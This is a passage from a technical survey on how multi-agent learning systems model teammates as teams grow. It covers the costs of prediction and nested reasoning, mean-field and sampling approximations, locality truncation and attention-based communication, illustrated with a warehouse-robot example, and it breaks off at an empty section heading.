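Using the predictions can take much more computation than making them. Wiggins, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Speed Performance of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, timed the training of ToM2C and found that each gradient update took about eight times as long when the number of agents doubled. They attribute this to the amount of state to process doubling and the worst-case communication quadrupling. This means update time grows with the cube of the team size, as does the number of local-graph links for a whole ToM2C team. If the trend continued, an update for 100 agents would take nearly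 3,000 times as long as one for seven. These are training times on one machine that does every agent's work, whereas deployed agents would split the work between them.

*A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes a similar problem in planning for robots and vehicles that treat the agents around them as players in a game. The usual solvers replace the game with a series of simpler problems, and the work for each grows with the cube of the number of players. Going from 10 players to 100 multiplies that work by 1,000, so the paper recommends including fewer players in the game.

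### Premise 2: a prediction needs information about its subject

If nothing in agent i's history depends on what agent j is doing, agent i cannot predict j's actions better than the base rate, however large its model is. Suppose warehouse robots drive forward on 60% of steps. A robot that knows nothing more about a distant teammate does best by predicting "forward" every time, and it will be right 60% of the time.

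A local view also covers a shrinking share of a growing team. A warehouse robot that sees only the 3 × 3 patch around it can see at most eight others, so at least one teammate is out of sight in a team of 10, at least 91 in a team of 100, and at least 991 in a team of 1,000. Memory helps for a while, since a robot may remember where it last met a teammate. POAM's predictions grew more confident during an episode as the agent saw more of its teammates, but an agent cannot learn this way about a teammate it never meets.

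An agent can predict some distant teammates without observing them. If every robot follows a timetable that all of them know, each can work out where the others are. The base rate is then close to certainty, and the timetable already provides the information a message would.

Otherwise the warehouse robots would have to send each other the missing information, such as the poses that ToM2C relies on, and predicting teammates' moves would no longer save much communication. A robot that can send its position could send its intended move using about the same amount of data, so the others wouldn't need to predict it.

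The bottleneck matters only if the teammates an agent cannot see affect what it should do. *ToM2C* also reports a test that limited how far the sensors could see one another. Each sensor neither modelled nor messaged teammates outside its view. With ten sensors and ten targets, the average reward fell only from 77.3 to 76.0. With four sensors and five targets it fell from 75.4 to 74.7, and with ten sensors and five targets it did not fall. Sensors that are far apart probably seldom compete for the same target.

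The reverse is true of the two loaded robots entering a corridor from opposite ends, because each most needs to know about a teammate just outside its view. An agent can therefore leave out most of its teammate models with little loss if it can observe the teammates that affect it, but better models will not help when those teammates are out of view.

### Premise 3: errors accumulate

If each prediction is right with probability p and mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them are right is p raised to the power N − 1.

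| Accuracy of each prediction | 9 teammates | 99 teammates | 999 teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 63% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 91% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 37% |

To keep a 90% chance of predicting every teammate correctly, an agent would need 98.8% accuracy per prediction with 9 teammates, 99.9% with 99 and 99.99% with 999. Each tenfold increase in the team requires about a tenfold cut in the error rate.

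Planning further ahead adds chances to be wrong about teammates. The cleaning robots of Czechowski and Oliehoek simulate up to ten steps ahead. In a team of four, a ten-step simulation contains 30 predictions about teammates, and if each prediction is 99% accurate, all 30 are right 74% of the time. In a team of 100, there would be 990 predictions, and about one simulation in 21,000 would be free of errors.

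Independence is a strong assumption, because an agent predicts every teammate from the same history, often with the same network, so its mistakes will tend to occur together. In the extreme case where it is either right about everybody or wrong about everybody, the chance of being right about everybody stays at 99% for any team size. With 99 teammates, the average is about one mistake per step whether or not the mistakes are correlated, but correlated mistakes occur in rare, large batches.

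A more important objection is that an agent may not need to be right about every teammate. In ToM2C, the sensors' goal predictions were right for 80.2% of sensor–target pairs. In a team of four sensors with five targets, each sensor makes 15 such predictions, and if the errors were independent, all 15 would be right only about 4% of the time. The team still covered 75.4% of the targets, compared with roughly 80% for a search procedure that could see everything. When the researchers removed the teammate models but kept the messages, coverage fell to 67.7%. That change also altered how the sensors chose whom to message, so the models may not account for the whole difference.

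The harm from prediction errors depends on how the reward combines the teammates' actions. If each wrong prediction reduces the reward by a fixed amount, the expected loss grows in proportion to team size, much more slowly than the table suggests. If the reward depends only on a total, such as how many robots are heading for the loading bay, errors partly cancel and the relative error can shrink as the team grows. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) gives a similarly mild bound for an agent that models only some of its neighbours. The reward it loses grows at most linearly with the error in its estimate of how many others take each action.

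The figures in the table apply in full to tasks where a single mistake causes failure. Crossing a crowded junction without hitting anyone is close to such a task, but even there only the cars that could reach the junction matter.

### Premise 4: teammates model back

A robot deciding whether to take the left corridor may need to predict whether a teammate will take it. The teammate's choice may depend on what it expects the first robot to do, and so on without end.

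*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) formalises this regress as the interactive POMDP. In an ordinary POMDP, the single-agent relative of the Dec-POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see the full state, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and updates it after each observation. In an interactive POMDP, agent i's belief covers pairs (s, mⱼ), where s is a state of the world and mⱼ is a possible model of agent j. The model includes what j has observed and a rule that turns those observations into actions. It may also include j's beliefs, among them its beliefs about i.

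They illustrate it with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. A player who listens hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. A lone player who hears two growls from the left can be 97% sure that the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door then earns about 6.7 points on average.

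A second player complicates this because the game places the tiger at random again whenever either player opens a door. If agent j opened a door after the first growl, agent i can no longer use that growl to locate the tiger. Agent i can listen for creaking doors, which reveal j's action with 90% accuracy, but it can better judge whether j opened a door if it also estimates whether j was confident enough to do so. To estimate this, i needs a belief about what j has heard. If j reasons in the same way, i also needs a belief about what j believes i has heard.

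Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make the problem finite by cutting off the regress at a chosen level:

- A level-0 agent has beliefs about the world only, and treats other agents as noise in it.
- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about the level-0 models of others.
- A level-l agent has beliefs about the world and about the models of others up to level l − 1.

If each level has at most M candidate models, solving the problem at level l means solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten candidates, that is about 10 at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Without a cut-off on the level, no algorithm can compute the solution exactly, because an agent that reasoned without limit would have to model the other agent's model of itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi liken this to the halting problem. But with a cut-off, an agent at level l may fail to predict one that reasons more deeply.

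The number of possible combinations of models grows exponentially with the number of other agents. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015) gives the example of police who watch protests at three sites, each of low, medium or high intensity, which makes 27 states. With nine protesters and ten candidate models for each, a belief over every combination of state and models needs 27 × 10⁹, or 27 billion, numbers. If the police instead keep a separate belief about each protester in each state, they need only 27 + 9 × 27 × 10 = 2,457.

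Keeping a separate belief about each protester therefore makes the growth linear instead of exponential. But the police can no longer represent the possibility that two protesters are coordinating, except to the extent that the state of the protests explains it. Sonu and colleagues knew of no earlier method that handled more than five agents without exploiting special structure in the problem. Their planner handled more than 1,000 by counting how many protesters took each action instead of tracking who took it.

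Even with separate beliefs, nesting multiplies the number of models. Suppose an agent keeps one best guess about each mind instead of several candidates. At depth 1, it models each of its teammates. At depth 2, it also models each teammate's model of every other agent, including the first agent. Depth 3 adds another layer of models.

| Models that one agent keeps | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
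| Depth 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Depth 2 | 90 | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| Depth 3 | 819 | 980,199 | 998,001,999 |

Measured times show the same kind of growth. A 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* timed one round of belief updates for teams of n = 5 to 40 agents. With depth-2 modelling, the time grew as n^1.80, which makes a round for 40 agents about 42 times as long as one for 5. With the paper's own method, which models what others believe but not what they believe about others' beliefs, the time grew as n^0.95, or about 7 times over the same range.

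However, agents may not need to reason many levels deep. Albrecht and Stone describe a study that fitted a model of nested reasoning to a large body of data on how people play games. On average, people reasoned roughly 1.5 levels deep. In experiments with artificial agents that played repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiated with each other, levels beyond the second brought no significant benefit.

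An agent can also predict behaviour without modelling the reasoning behind it. ToM2C's goal-inference network learns from what teammates chose in training, so it can pick up patterns in a sensor's choices that come from its beliefs about others without representing those beliefs. *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2021) has each agent estimate its partner's private information and what the partner believes about the agent's own, but does not model deeper beliefs. Deeper reasoning can still affect behaviour because each agent's learned estimates adapt to how the other acts. The paper tests this with only two players. The method's update also checks every possible combination of the other agents' private information, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with team size unless the agent treats teammates separately.

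### Premise 5: teammates keep learning

A teammate model is accurate only for the policy that produced its training data. While the whole team is learning, those policies keep changing.

In ToM2C, the policy takes predictions from models of teammates as input, and those models learn to predict what the policies choose. The researchers expected each to keep disturbing the other if both learned at once, so they freeze the models during reinforcement learning, save the data, and train the models after every five updates of the rest of the system. The models therefore lag by up to five updates, regardless of team size. All agents share one set of parameters, and a larger team produces more training examples per step.

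When each agent keeps its own models and adapts separately, training takes longer as the population grows. In Czechowski and Oliehoek's method, the robots take turns updating their models, so a full round with 100 robots would take 100 generations of simulation and training, compared with two for a pair.

Their analysis also shows that an outdated model isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose robot j adapts to robot i, and i then adapts to j. Robot j's assumption about i is now false, but i changed only in a way that raised the team's expected reward or left it the same. If the models copied each policy perfectly and the search were long enough, the expected reward would therefore never fall from one generation to the next. The process would end in a Nash equilibrium, where no robot can improve the result by changing its behaviour alone. Imperfect models remove this guarantee, and even at the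 equilibrium the team might do better if several robots changed together.

The problem also ends when training does, if the team then keeps its policies fixed. It returns if engineers later update some of the robots, or if the team includes unfamiliar agents like those POAM is designed to handle.

### Language-model agents that predicted one another

The experiments so far have used small, specialised networks. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, a paper from September 2026, tested teammate modelling in large language models, where an agent predicts its teammates by writing the predictions out as text. The agents in a team were copies of one model and could not communicate. They differed only in a label, such as "Leader" or "Follower". Three of the methods relied on theory of mind:

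- Classic ToM has an agent predict the others' next actions, choose the best response, and correct its beliefs when a prediction fails.
- ProAgent infers the intentions behind the others' actions and plans to complement them.
- HypMinds keeps several hypotheses about the others' strategies and tests them.

In the first benchmark, two agents had ten steps to take eight targets, and at each step they chose simultaneously. In some episodes a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, so they had to divide the targets, while in others it counted only if both chose it together, so they had to converge.

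When the agents had to converge, the three methods predicted the teammate's choice correctly in 74% to 92% of cases. When they had to divide the targets, accuracy was only about 30% after the first step, and seeing the teammate's past actions did not raise it. This was better than the 12.5% expected from guessing randomly among eight targets, but the predictions were poor where the agents most needed them. Yuan, Fang and colleagues attribute this to symmetry. An agent that predicts a copy of itself repeats its own reasoning, and if both then move away from the target they expect the other to take, they can collide again on the next one.

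The theory-of-mind methods completed 66% to 73% of the episodes that required division, compared with 41% for ReAct, which does not predict teammates. In the episodes that required convergence, they completed 62% to 87%, compared with 97% for ReAct. Each agent had only one teammate to model, so team size cannot explain these differences. A prediction can therefore fail, or mislead the agent that makes it, even in the smallest possible team.

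With two to five agents, all three methods named every other agent at each step, so the number of predictions grew by one with each added agent. The evidence about size comes from tests with up to 100 agents in GovSim, a simulation in which agents harvest from a shared resource that collapses if they take too much.

| Method, with 100 agents | Other agents named per step, of 99 | Decisions lost |
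|---|---|---|
| HypMinds | 92 | 48% |
| Classic ToM | 26 | 37% |
| ProAgent | 6 | 7% |

An agent lost its decision and made a default move when its output exceeded the length limit or the program could not parse it. The average number of agents named excludes responses that hit the length limit, so it probably understates how many teammates the agents tried to list. ProAgent kept most of its decisions by ignoring almost all of its teammates. A higher length limit would presumably have saved some of the lost decisions, but it would have made outputs longer and more expensive.

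It is harder to tell how much this hurt the result. Every method except the researchers' own did worse as agents were added and had nearly collapsed by 50 agents, even the methods that make no predictions. The task also became harder, because the resource stayed the same size. With 100 agents, the sustainable harvest was half a unit each, but agents could take only whole units. HypMinds agents, which named the most teammates, also requested more restrained harvests in the first round than Classic ToM or ProAgent agents, so the long lists may have helped when an agent managed to finish them.

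Yuan, Fang and colleagues propose that each agent should work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that matches its label. An agent's reasoning does not get longer as the team grows, and performance stayed close to perfect with two to five agents. With 50, the agents sustained the resource for more than half the game. The method requires every agent to see the same scene, a condition that warehouse robots with a 3 × 3 view do not meet.

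### What more computing can and cannot fix

Of the argument's premises, only the need for information sets a limit on growing teams that more computing cannot remove. A larger network or more training can reduce an agent's errors about its teammates, but not the errors that come from never having observed them. In a warehouse team of 100, a robot that is right 60% of the time about each of at least 91 unseen teammates has practically no chance of being right about them all. If the task depends on that, the robot needs a message or a rule known to everyone. The limit does not apply if the task depends only on nearby robots or on totals.

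An agent that models every teammate in a population of N must make N − 1 predictions, so its computation grows without limit as the population grows. Whether this is a problem in practice depends on the kind of agent. Evaluating a small network 999 times takes little computation, but language-model agents already lose many of their decisions when they have to write about 99 teammates.

Unlimited nesting is impossible to compute even with two agents, so that problem doesn't come from team size. At a fixed depth l, the work grows roughly as N to the power l, though a designer can reduce it by choosing a lower depth or by learning to predict behaviour directly. Outdated models add to the work of training, in proportion to team size when agents take turns to adapt, and hardly at all when they share one model. Apart from the need for information, then, the problem with modelling everyone is the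 amount of work it takes. How soon that becomes impractical depends on the size of the model, the depth of the reasoning, and above all whether an agent has to model everyone.

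## Modelling a few agents, or the crowd, in place of everyone

Whether an agent has to model all its teammates depends on what it can assume about them. If they are interchangeable, it can treat them as a crowd. If they fall into a few types, it can model a sample of each. If their influence fades with distance, it can ignore those far away. A warehouse of 100 robots, where one robot holds the only key to a storeroom, is an awkward case for testing these assumptions. At each step a robot heads for the storeroom, heads elsewhere or waits. A robot with a delivery for the storeroom should go there only if the key holder is going too, and it hardly matters what the other 98 do.

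### Counting actions instead of tracking agents

Each robot has 99 teammates with three possible actions each, so its teammates have 3⁹⁹ joint actions, or about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷. Often a robot needs only the number of teammates choosing each action, for example to avoid a crowded corridor. A set of these counts is called a count profile, and n agents choosing among m actions have C(n + m − 1, m − 1) possible profiles. For 99 agents and three actions, that is 101 × 100 / 2 = 5,050 profiles.

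Sonu and colleagues used counts to plan for more than 1,000 protesters, and they state when counts can replace individual actions. They sort agents into frames, groups with the same capabilities and preferences, such as peaceful and disruptive protesters. Counts are enough if swapping the actions of two agents in the same frame changes neither the probabilities of the next state, nor those of what the planner observes, nor the reward. The planner then only has to track how many agents in each frame take each action. It can also drop counts that don't matter in a given situation. For example, the reward for policing one protest site does not depend on how many people are moving between the other two. With both simplifications and only a sample of the possible observations, planning took about six hours. The number of possible observation histories still grows with every step the planner looks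 ahead.

The number of profiles also grows, though far more slowly than the number of joint actions. There are 500,500 profiles with 999 teammates and three actions, and about 3.9 trillion with 99 teammates and ten actions. Listing every profile is therefore practical only when agents are anonymous and have few actions.

The key holder breaks anonymity, because swapping its action with another robot's can change whether the storeroom opens. A designer can handle this by giving the key holder its own frame. The other 98 teammates then have 4,950 profiles, and the key holder's three actions bring the total to 14,850, less than three times as many as before. The number of profiles rises with the number of frames. Two frames of 50 and 49 robots have about 1.7 million profiles, and if every robot has its own frame, the total is 3⁹⁹ again. The designer also has to know in advance which differences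 matter, unless the agents learn the groupings in training, as those of Vora and colleagues do.

### Learning against the average teammate

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to agents that learn. Agent j wants to estimate Qⱼ(s, **a**), the total reward it can expect after joint action **a** in state s. The number of joint actions makes this hopeless for a large team, so Yang and colleagues first assume that the value is an average over pairs of agents:

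Qⱼ(s, **a**) = (1/Nⱼ) Σₖ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, aₖ), summed over agent j's Nⱼ neighbours k.

They then write each action as a list with a 1 for the chosen action and a 0 for every other. If two of four neighbours head for the storeroom, one heads elsewhere and one waits, the average action ā is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). This is the count profile divided by the number of neighbours. Each neighbour's action deviates somewhat from ā, but the deviations add up to zero. When Yang and colleagues expand Qⱼ around ā as a Taylor series, the first-order terms therefore cancel exactly. Dropping the second-order terms gives

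Qⱼ(s, **a**) ≈ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, ā).

Agent j now learns how to respond to one imaginary average neighbour, so the description of its neighbours' actions has the same length whether it has four neighbours or 400.

The dropped terms are not necessarily small. They add up to at most M, a measure of how sharply Qⱼ can curve, and this limit does not shrink as neighbours are added. Yang and colleagues argue that the terms tend to cancel when neighbours are alike and interact locally, which is plausible but not guaranteed. The pairwise assumption may also cause error. *Many Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2021) uses a four-agent example to argue that this error can be significant.

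However, the final formula can represent some rewards that the pairwise sum in its derivation cannot. For example, if a door opens only when two teammates push it together, one push alone earns nothing, so no sum over pairs can represent the reward. But a network that receives ā can still learn that the door opens once enough neighbours are pushing.

The average action doesn't show whether the key holder is heading for the storeroom, because it stays the same if the key holder and an ordinary robot swap actions. If ten of the 99 teammates are heading there, and the key holder is no likelier than anyone else to be among them, the robot can only infer a chance of about 10% that the door will open. More training can't improve this estimate, because the input lacks the information needed. Adding the key holder's own action as an input would solve the problem.

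The robot also has to find out the average action. Yang and colleagues assume that agents can observe one another's previous actions. In the warehouse, the robot would have to receive the average over the whole team by message.

Their largest test used up to 1,000 agents. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the team earns x · exp(−(x − 400)² / 200²), where x is the sum of the numbers. With 100 agents, all six methods did very well. With 500 and 1,000, the two mean-field methods still learned the task, but the other four, including one with a centralised critic, failed to learn at all.

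The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of population size, because the larger tests also start much further from a solution. The best total is about 445, and 100 agents who pick at random average 450, so they are nearly perfect before any training. With 500 agents, random picks average 2,250, where the reward is practically zero. The task also suits the method unusually well. Its reward depends only on the total, so ā leaves out nothing that matters.

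A simulated battle between two armies of 64 is a harder test, because the positions of individual agents matter. Q-learning with mean-field inputs beat independent Q-learning, in which each agent ignores what the others do. But actor-critic training with mean-field inputs did far worse than independent Q-learning, so the training method evidently mattered at least as much as whether the agents received the average action. Yang and colleagues found the same ranking with armies of 8, 144 and 256.

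### Large populations that share policies

Mean-field models treat the population as infinite. In a mean-field game, each agent is self-interested and interacts only with the distribution of all the others over possible states. The cooperative version is called mean-field control. Both assume that agents are anonymous and have the same rewards and rules of movement. If a finite team of N agents uses the best policy for the infinite population, the error is of order 1/√N, so the approximation improves as the team grows.

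Many methods train one policy centrally and give it to every agent. In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, Benjamin and Abate (2023) instead let agents train separately and exchange information over a network. They proved that the amount of experience this takes lies between what a central learner needs and what agents learning alone need. None of the three theoretical algorithms converged in practice, so they also tested them with more practical settings, where networked agents learned considerably faster than agents learning alone and often did about as well as a central learner. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (2024) uses neural networks, and in its additional tasks networked agents generally earned more reward than both a central learner and agents learning alone.

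Benjamin and Abate (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, moved to cooperative tasks with 500 agents on a grid, each with its own network. Agents within broadcast range communicate for three purposes:

- They share where they are, to estimate how the population is distributed.
- They share their latest rewards, to estimate the population's average reward.
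- They share their policies. Each agent tries out its newly trained policy for some steps, adds up the reward it earned, and broadcasts the total along with its network's parameters. Each receiver then adopts one of the policies on offer, with better totals more likely to win.

The researchers compared networked agents with agents learning alone and with a central learner in six games, using a single round of communication each time. Networked agents beat lone learners in all six, at every broadcast range. In the four games that reward agents for spreading out, they also beat the central learner at every range, and shorter ranges generally worked better because too much copying makes everyone behave alike. In the two games that reward gathering, they beat the central learner only at longer ranges.

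The central learner was a weak baseline because it copies one arbitrary agent's update to the whole population, however bad that update is. A central learner that tested several updates before choosing one would presumably do much better, although it would need a channel to every agent.

The results also provide little evidence about whether agents can estimate a crowd from local messages. When Benjamin and Abate removed parts of the method in turn, they found that most of the advantage came from sharing policies. Their tasks have steady solutions, so an agent could act well knowing only its own state. The experiments are mainly evidence that communication speeds up training in large populations. The designer also chooses what the messages contain. Because the communication range is a fraction of the grid's diagonal, each agent would receive more messages if the same grid held more agents.

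Policy sharing could even do harm in the warehouse. If the key holder earned the most reward, the other robots would tend to copy its policy, which is useless without a key.

### Modelling a sample

Pollsters estimate the views of millions from interviews with about a thousand people. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* applies the same idea to robots that fight wildfires without communicating. Robots leave to refill their suppressant tanks and come back later, so each one has to predict which others are present as well as what they will do. For each type of neighbour, such as ground firefighters or helicopters, a robot fully models only a few, calculates what share of them will take each action, and assumes that the same shares hold for all its neighbours of that type.

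The paper proves how many neighbours are enough. Let N be the number of neighbours of one type, e the largest acceptable error in any share, and t a value from Student's t-distribution, about 2 for 95% confidence. The robot needs to model at least

n = N · (t/2e)² / (N − 1 + (t/2e)²)

neighbours. The paper gives the case of 50 neighbours, where an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 34 models and an error of 0.2 takes 18. That saves little, but the saving grows quickly with N. By the same formula, an error of 0.1 takes 51 models out of 99 neighbours, 90 out of 999, and no more than 99 however many there are. The number of models each agent needs is therefore bounded in the strict sense. Higher precision is expensive, since an error of 0.01 can take nearly 10,000 models.

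The paper's upper bound on the reward lost to sampling is too loose to be useful in practice, because it is proportional to both the number of possible count profiles and the error in each profile's estimated probability. The largest test had almost 9.7 million profiles, so the bound would exceed the largest possible loss unless the error for each profile was below about one in ten million.

In experiments, teams of up to 50 robots fought fires that took 10, 20 or 30 of them to bring under control. The sampling planner earned significantly more than two simpler methods in four of five scenarios, and matched the better of them in the fifth. In the four more complicated scenarios, robots did better when they modelled fewer neighbours. Each robot had a fixed time to plan, five seconds in most scenarios, and could simulate more possible futures when it had fewer models to run. Sampling hurt only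 in the simplest scenario, where there was time to model everyone.

Sampling has similar guarantees in learning. In *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy that takes account of only k of n agents falls short of the best possible policy by an amount of order 1/√k. This bound does not grow with n, and halving it takes about four times as many sampled agents. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) proves a gap of the same order when agents learn to respond to one another. Training can still require an extremely large number of samples, because one factor in that number is k raised to the number of states an agent can be in. With 50 sampled agents and ten states, that factor alone is about 10¹⁷.

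If a warehouse robot samples 51 of its 99 teammates at random, it misses the key holder almost half the time. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only shares of the population, and one robot in 99 is about 1%, well within an error of 0.1. The wildfire planner instead samples separately for each action, among the neighbours able to take it. If the designer lists "unlock the storeroom" as an action, only the key holder can take it, so the planner always includes that robot. This solves the problem of whom to model, though the robot still needs information about the key holder to predict where it is going.

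### Ignoring distant agents

A traffic light affects the next junction within a minute and a junction across town much later, if at all. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, prove a version of this for agents at the nodes of a fixed graph. An agent's next state depends on its own action, its current state and the current states of its direct neighbours. Each agent acts on its own state alone and earns its own reward, and the team's reward is the average of these.

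Let Qᵢ be the total discounted reward that agent i can expect, given everyone's states and actions. If two situations are identical within κ hops of agent i and differ only further away, then

|Qᵢ − Qᵢ′| ≤ c · ρ^(κ+1), with ρ between 0 and 1.

Qu and colleagues call this exponential decay. It lets agent i learn an estimate of Qᵢ from the agents within κ hops, with an error no larger than the right-hand side. Under their assumptions, it always holds with ρ = γ, the discount factor, and with c equal to the most reward an agent could collect. This is because a change κ + 1 hops away needs κ + 1 steps to reach agent i, and by then discounting has multiplied its effect by γ^(κ+1). *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) restates the result for agents that also see their neighbours' states.

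Exponential decay can still be slow, however. On a large square grid where each agent has four neighbours, the neighbourhood size needed to reduce the error to 1% of c depends heavily on ρ.

| Decay rate ρ | Hops needed | Agents within that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 3,785 |
| 0.99 | 458 | 420,445 |

With a typical discount factor γ of 0.99, each agent in a team of 1,000 would have to model all the others. Faster decay is possible when each agent's state soon stops depending on where it started, so Qu and colleagues also prove a version with a decay rate ρ below γ.

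Their algorithm stores a table with an entry for every combination of states and actions in the neighbourhood. With two states and two actions per agent, the table has 1,024 entries for one hop on the grid and 67 million for two. The table doesn't grow with the team, but it limits the method to very small neighbourhoods unless a neural network replaces it. Agents have to exchange information with everyone in the neighbourhood during training, but don't need to communicate afterwards.

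The influence of distant agents may not decay at all when the aim is a high long-run average reward, with no discounting. Suppose the first robot in a row never changes state and each of the others copies the state of the one before it. The last robot's average reward then depends entirely on the first, however long the row is. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, show that such problems can be as hard as colouring a graph, which has no known efficient solution.

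They also give a condition under which influence still decays. Let Cᵢⱼ be the most that a change in agent j's state can shift the probabilities of agent i's next state, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete control. Agent i's influence on itself, Cᵢᵢ, also counts changes in its own action. If Cᵢⱼ summed over all agents j, including i itself, is less than 1 for every agent i, influence decays exponentially. Influence also decayed in most of the problems they generated at random.

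Even on its own, a warehouse robot that moves reliably fails the condition. Its position and action determine its next position, so Cᵢᵢ = 1. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so influence may still fade among such robots, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The researchers demonstrated the method on a wireless network with 25 users and a neighbourhood of one hop.

Truncation fails for a different reason when there is a key holder. In this model, the key holder has to be a direct neighbour of every robot that delivers to the storeroom, because it directly affects whether their deliveries succeed. If all the other robots deliver there, the key holder's neighbourhood contains the whole team. Even with two states and two actions per robot, its table would need 4¹⁰⁰ entries, about 10⁶⁰. If the designer leaves those links out, the graph misdescribes the warehouse and the error limit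 no longer applies.

A message would take far less work. If the key holder broadcast its position and destination at every step, each of the other robots would receive one extra message, however large the team. The robots would still have to know whose broadcasts to act on, which would change whenever another robot took the key.

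## Whether attention bounds the cost

Attention lets a robot pick out the key holder's broadcasts without knowing in advance who holds the key. Every message includes a short description of whom it is for, and each receiver compares that description with its current needs.

Surveys disagree about whether attention helps communication scale to larger teams. Chen and colleagues call attention-based communication more scalable than CommNet's averaging, which they treat as a central network and a single point of failure. Wittner finds that pairwise scoring adds overhead, which suggests the opposite. These judgements concern different costs, and attention affects some of the five costs of communication much more than others.

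### How TarMAC weighs messages

Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, gave learned communication its best-known form of attention. At each step, agent i broadcasts a signature sᵢ, a list of 16 numbers that describes the intended recipients, and a value vᵢ, a list of 32 numbers that holds the content. At the next step, agent j computes a query qⱼ, also 16 numbers long, from its own internal state. It then calculates

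αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ · sᵢ / √16) / Σₖ exp(qⱼ · sₖ / √16), and cⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢ vᵢ.

The product qⱼ · sᵢ multiplies the query and signature entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the two match. The formula on the left is the softmax, and both sums run over all N messages, including agent j's own. Agent j then uses the weighted average cⱼ to choose its action.

In the warehouse, the key holder could learn to send a signature that matches the query of any robot with a storeroom delivery. If another robot took the key, that robot would start sending the signature, and nobody would have to update a list of names. The agents learn this from reward through gradients, as in CommNet.

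Das and colleagues tested TarMAC on the harder version of CommNet's road junction task, with up to 20 cars. Without communication, 74.1% of runs succeeded. CommNet reached 78.9%, TarMAC 84.6%, and TarMAC with two rounds of messages per step 97.1%. Attention helped less in a search game with four agents. When all four looked for the same colour on a large map, TarMAC and plain averaging both succeeded 89.5% of the time. When the group had to find three different colours, TarMAC succeeded 85.8% of the time and averaging 82.4%, a gap not much wider than the error bars.

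### Every message still has to arrive

An agent computes a message's weight from its signature, which arrives with the message. The agent has therefore already received the message when it assigns a weight near zero, so a low weight saves no bandwidth. A team of N agents still delivers N(N − 1) messages per round, as CommNet does.

TarMAC's messages contain 48 numbers, or 192 bytes at four bytes a number. A thousand agents would deliver about 192 megabytes per round, close to CommNet's 200 megabytes. Radio broadcasts would reduce the number of transmissions, but each agent would still receive 999 messages. A second round would double these totals.

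Shorter messages reduce traffic by a fixed factor, but it still grows with the square of the number of agents. On the hard junction, Das and colleagues cut the value from 64 numbers to one with little loss in performance, and adding a second round of communication improved results far more than lengthening messages did. Over two rounds with one-number values, each agent sends 34 numbers, including signatures, compared with 48 for one round of the standard message.

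Scoring messages takes a deployed agent little computation. In a team of 1,000, an agent does 16 multiplications per signature and 32 per value, or about 48,000 per round, which a modern processor finishes in well under a millisecond. Receiving the messages is likely to become a problem long before scoring them does. In training, however, one machine usually does the computation for the whole team, so it has to compute a million weights for every round of every simulated step and store them until backpropagation has used them.

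Attention can also act before an agent sends a message. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026), a paper on efficient messages, distinguishes TarMAC from schemes such as ATOC and MAGIC, which use attention to choose which links to open. Whether this gating saves bandwidth depends on what an agent has to know before it decides to open a link.

### How a growing team dilutes attention

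Suppose a robot receives N − 1 messages, leaving its own aside. One is relevant and scores 3 higher than the rest, which all score the same. The relevant message gets the weight

e³ / (e³ + N − 2), where e³ is about 20.

As the team grows, each extra message adds 1 to the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. Keeping the weight at w therefore requires a score gap of ln(N − 2) + ln(w / (1 − w)), which grows by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in team size.

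| | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the relevant message, with a gap of 3 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Gap needed to keep the weight at 0.72 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Weight if scores are also multiplied in proportion to ln(N − 1) | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

With 1,000 agents, 98% of the attention weight goes to irrelevant messages. The damage depends on what those messages contain. If their values vary independently around zero, they partly cancel, and the key holder's message is about 7 times as strong as the combined noise with 10 agents, twice as strong with 100 and only 0.6 times as strong with 1,000. This decline is slower than the decline in the message's share of the weight.

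Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if all scores lie within a fixed range of width δ, no weight among n items can exceed e^δ / n, so every weight shrinks towards zero as n grows. They also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp at that size but spread out as they doubled the number of items.

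### Sharper scores and more heads

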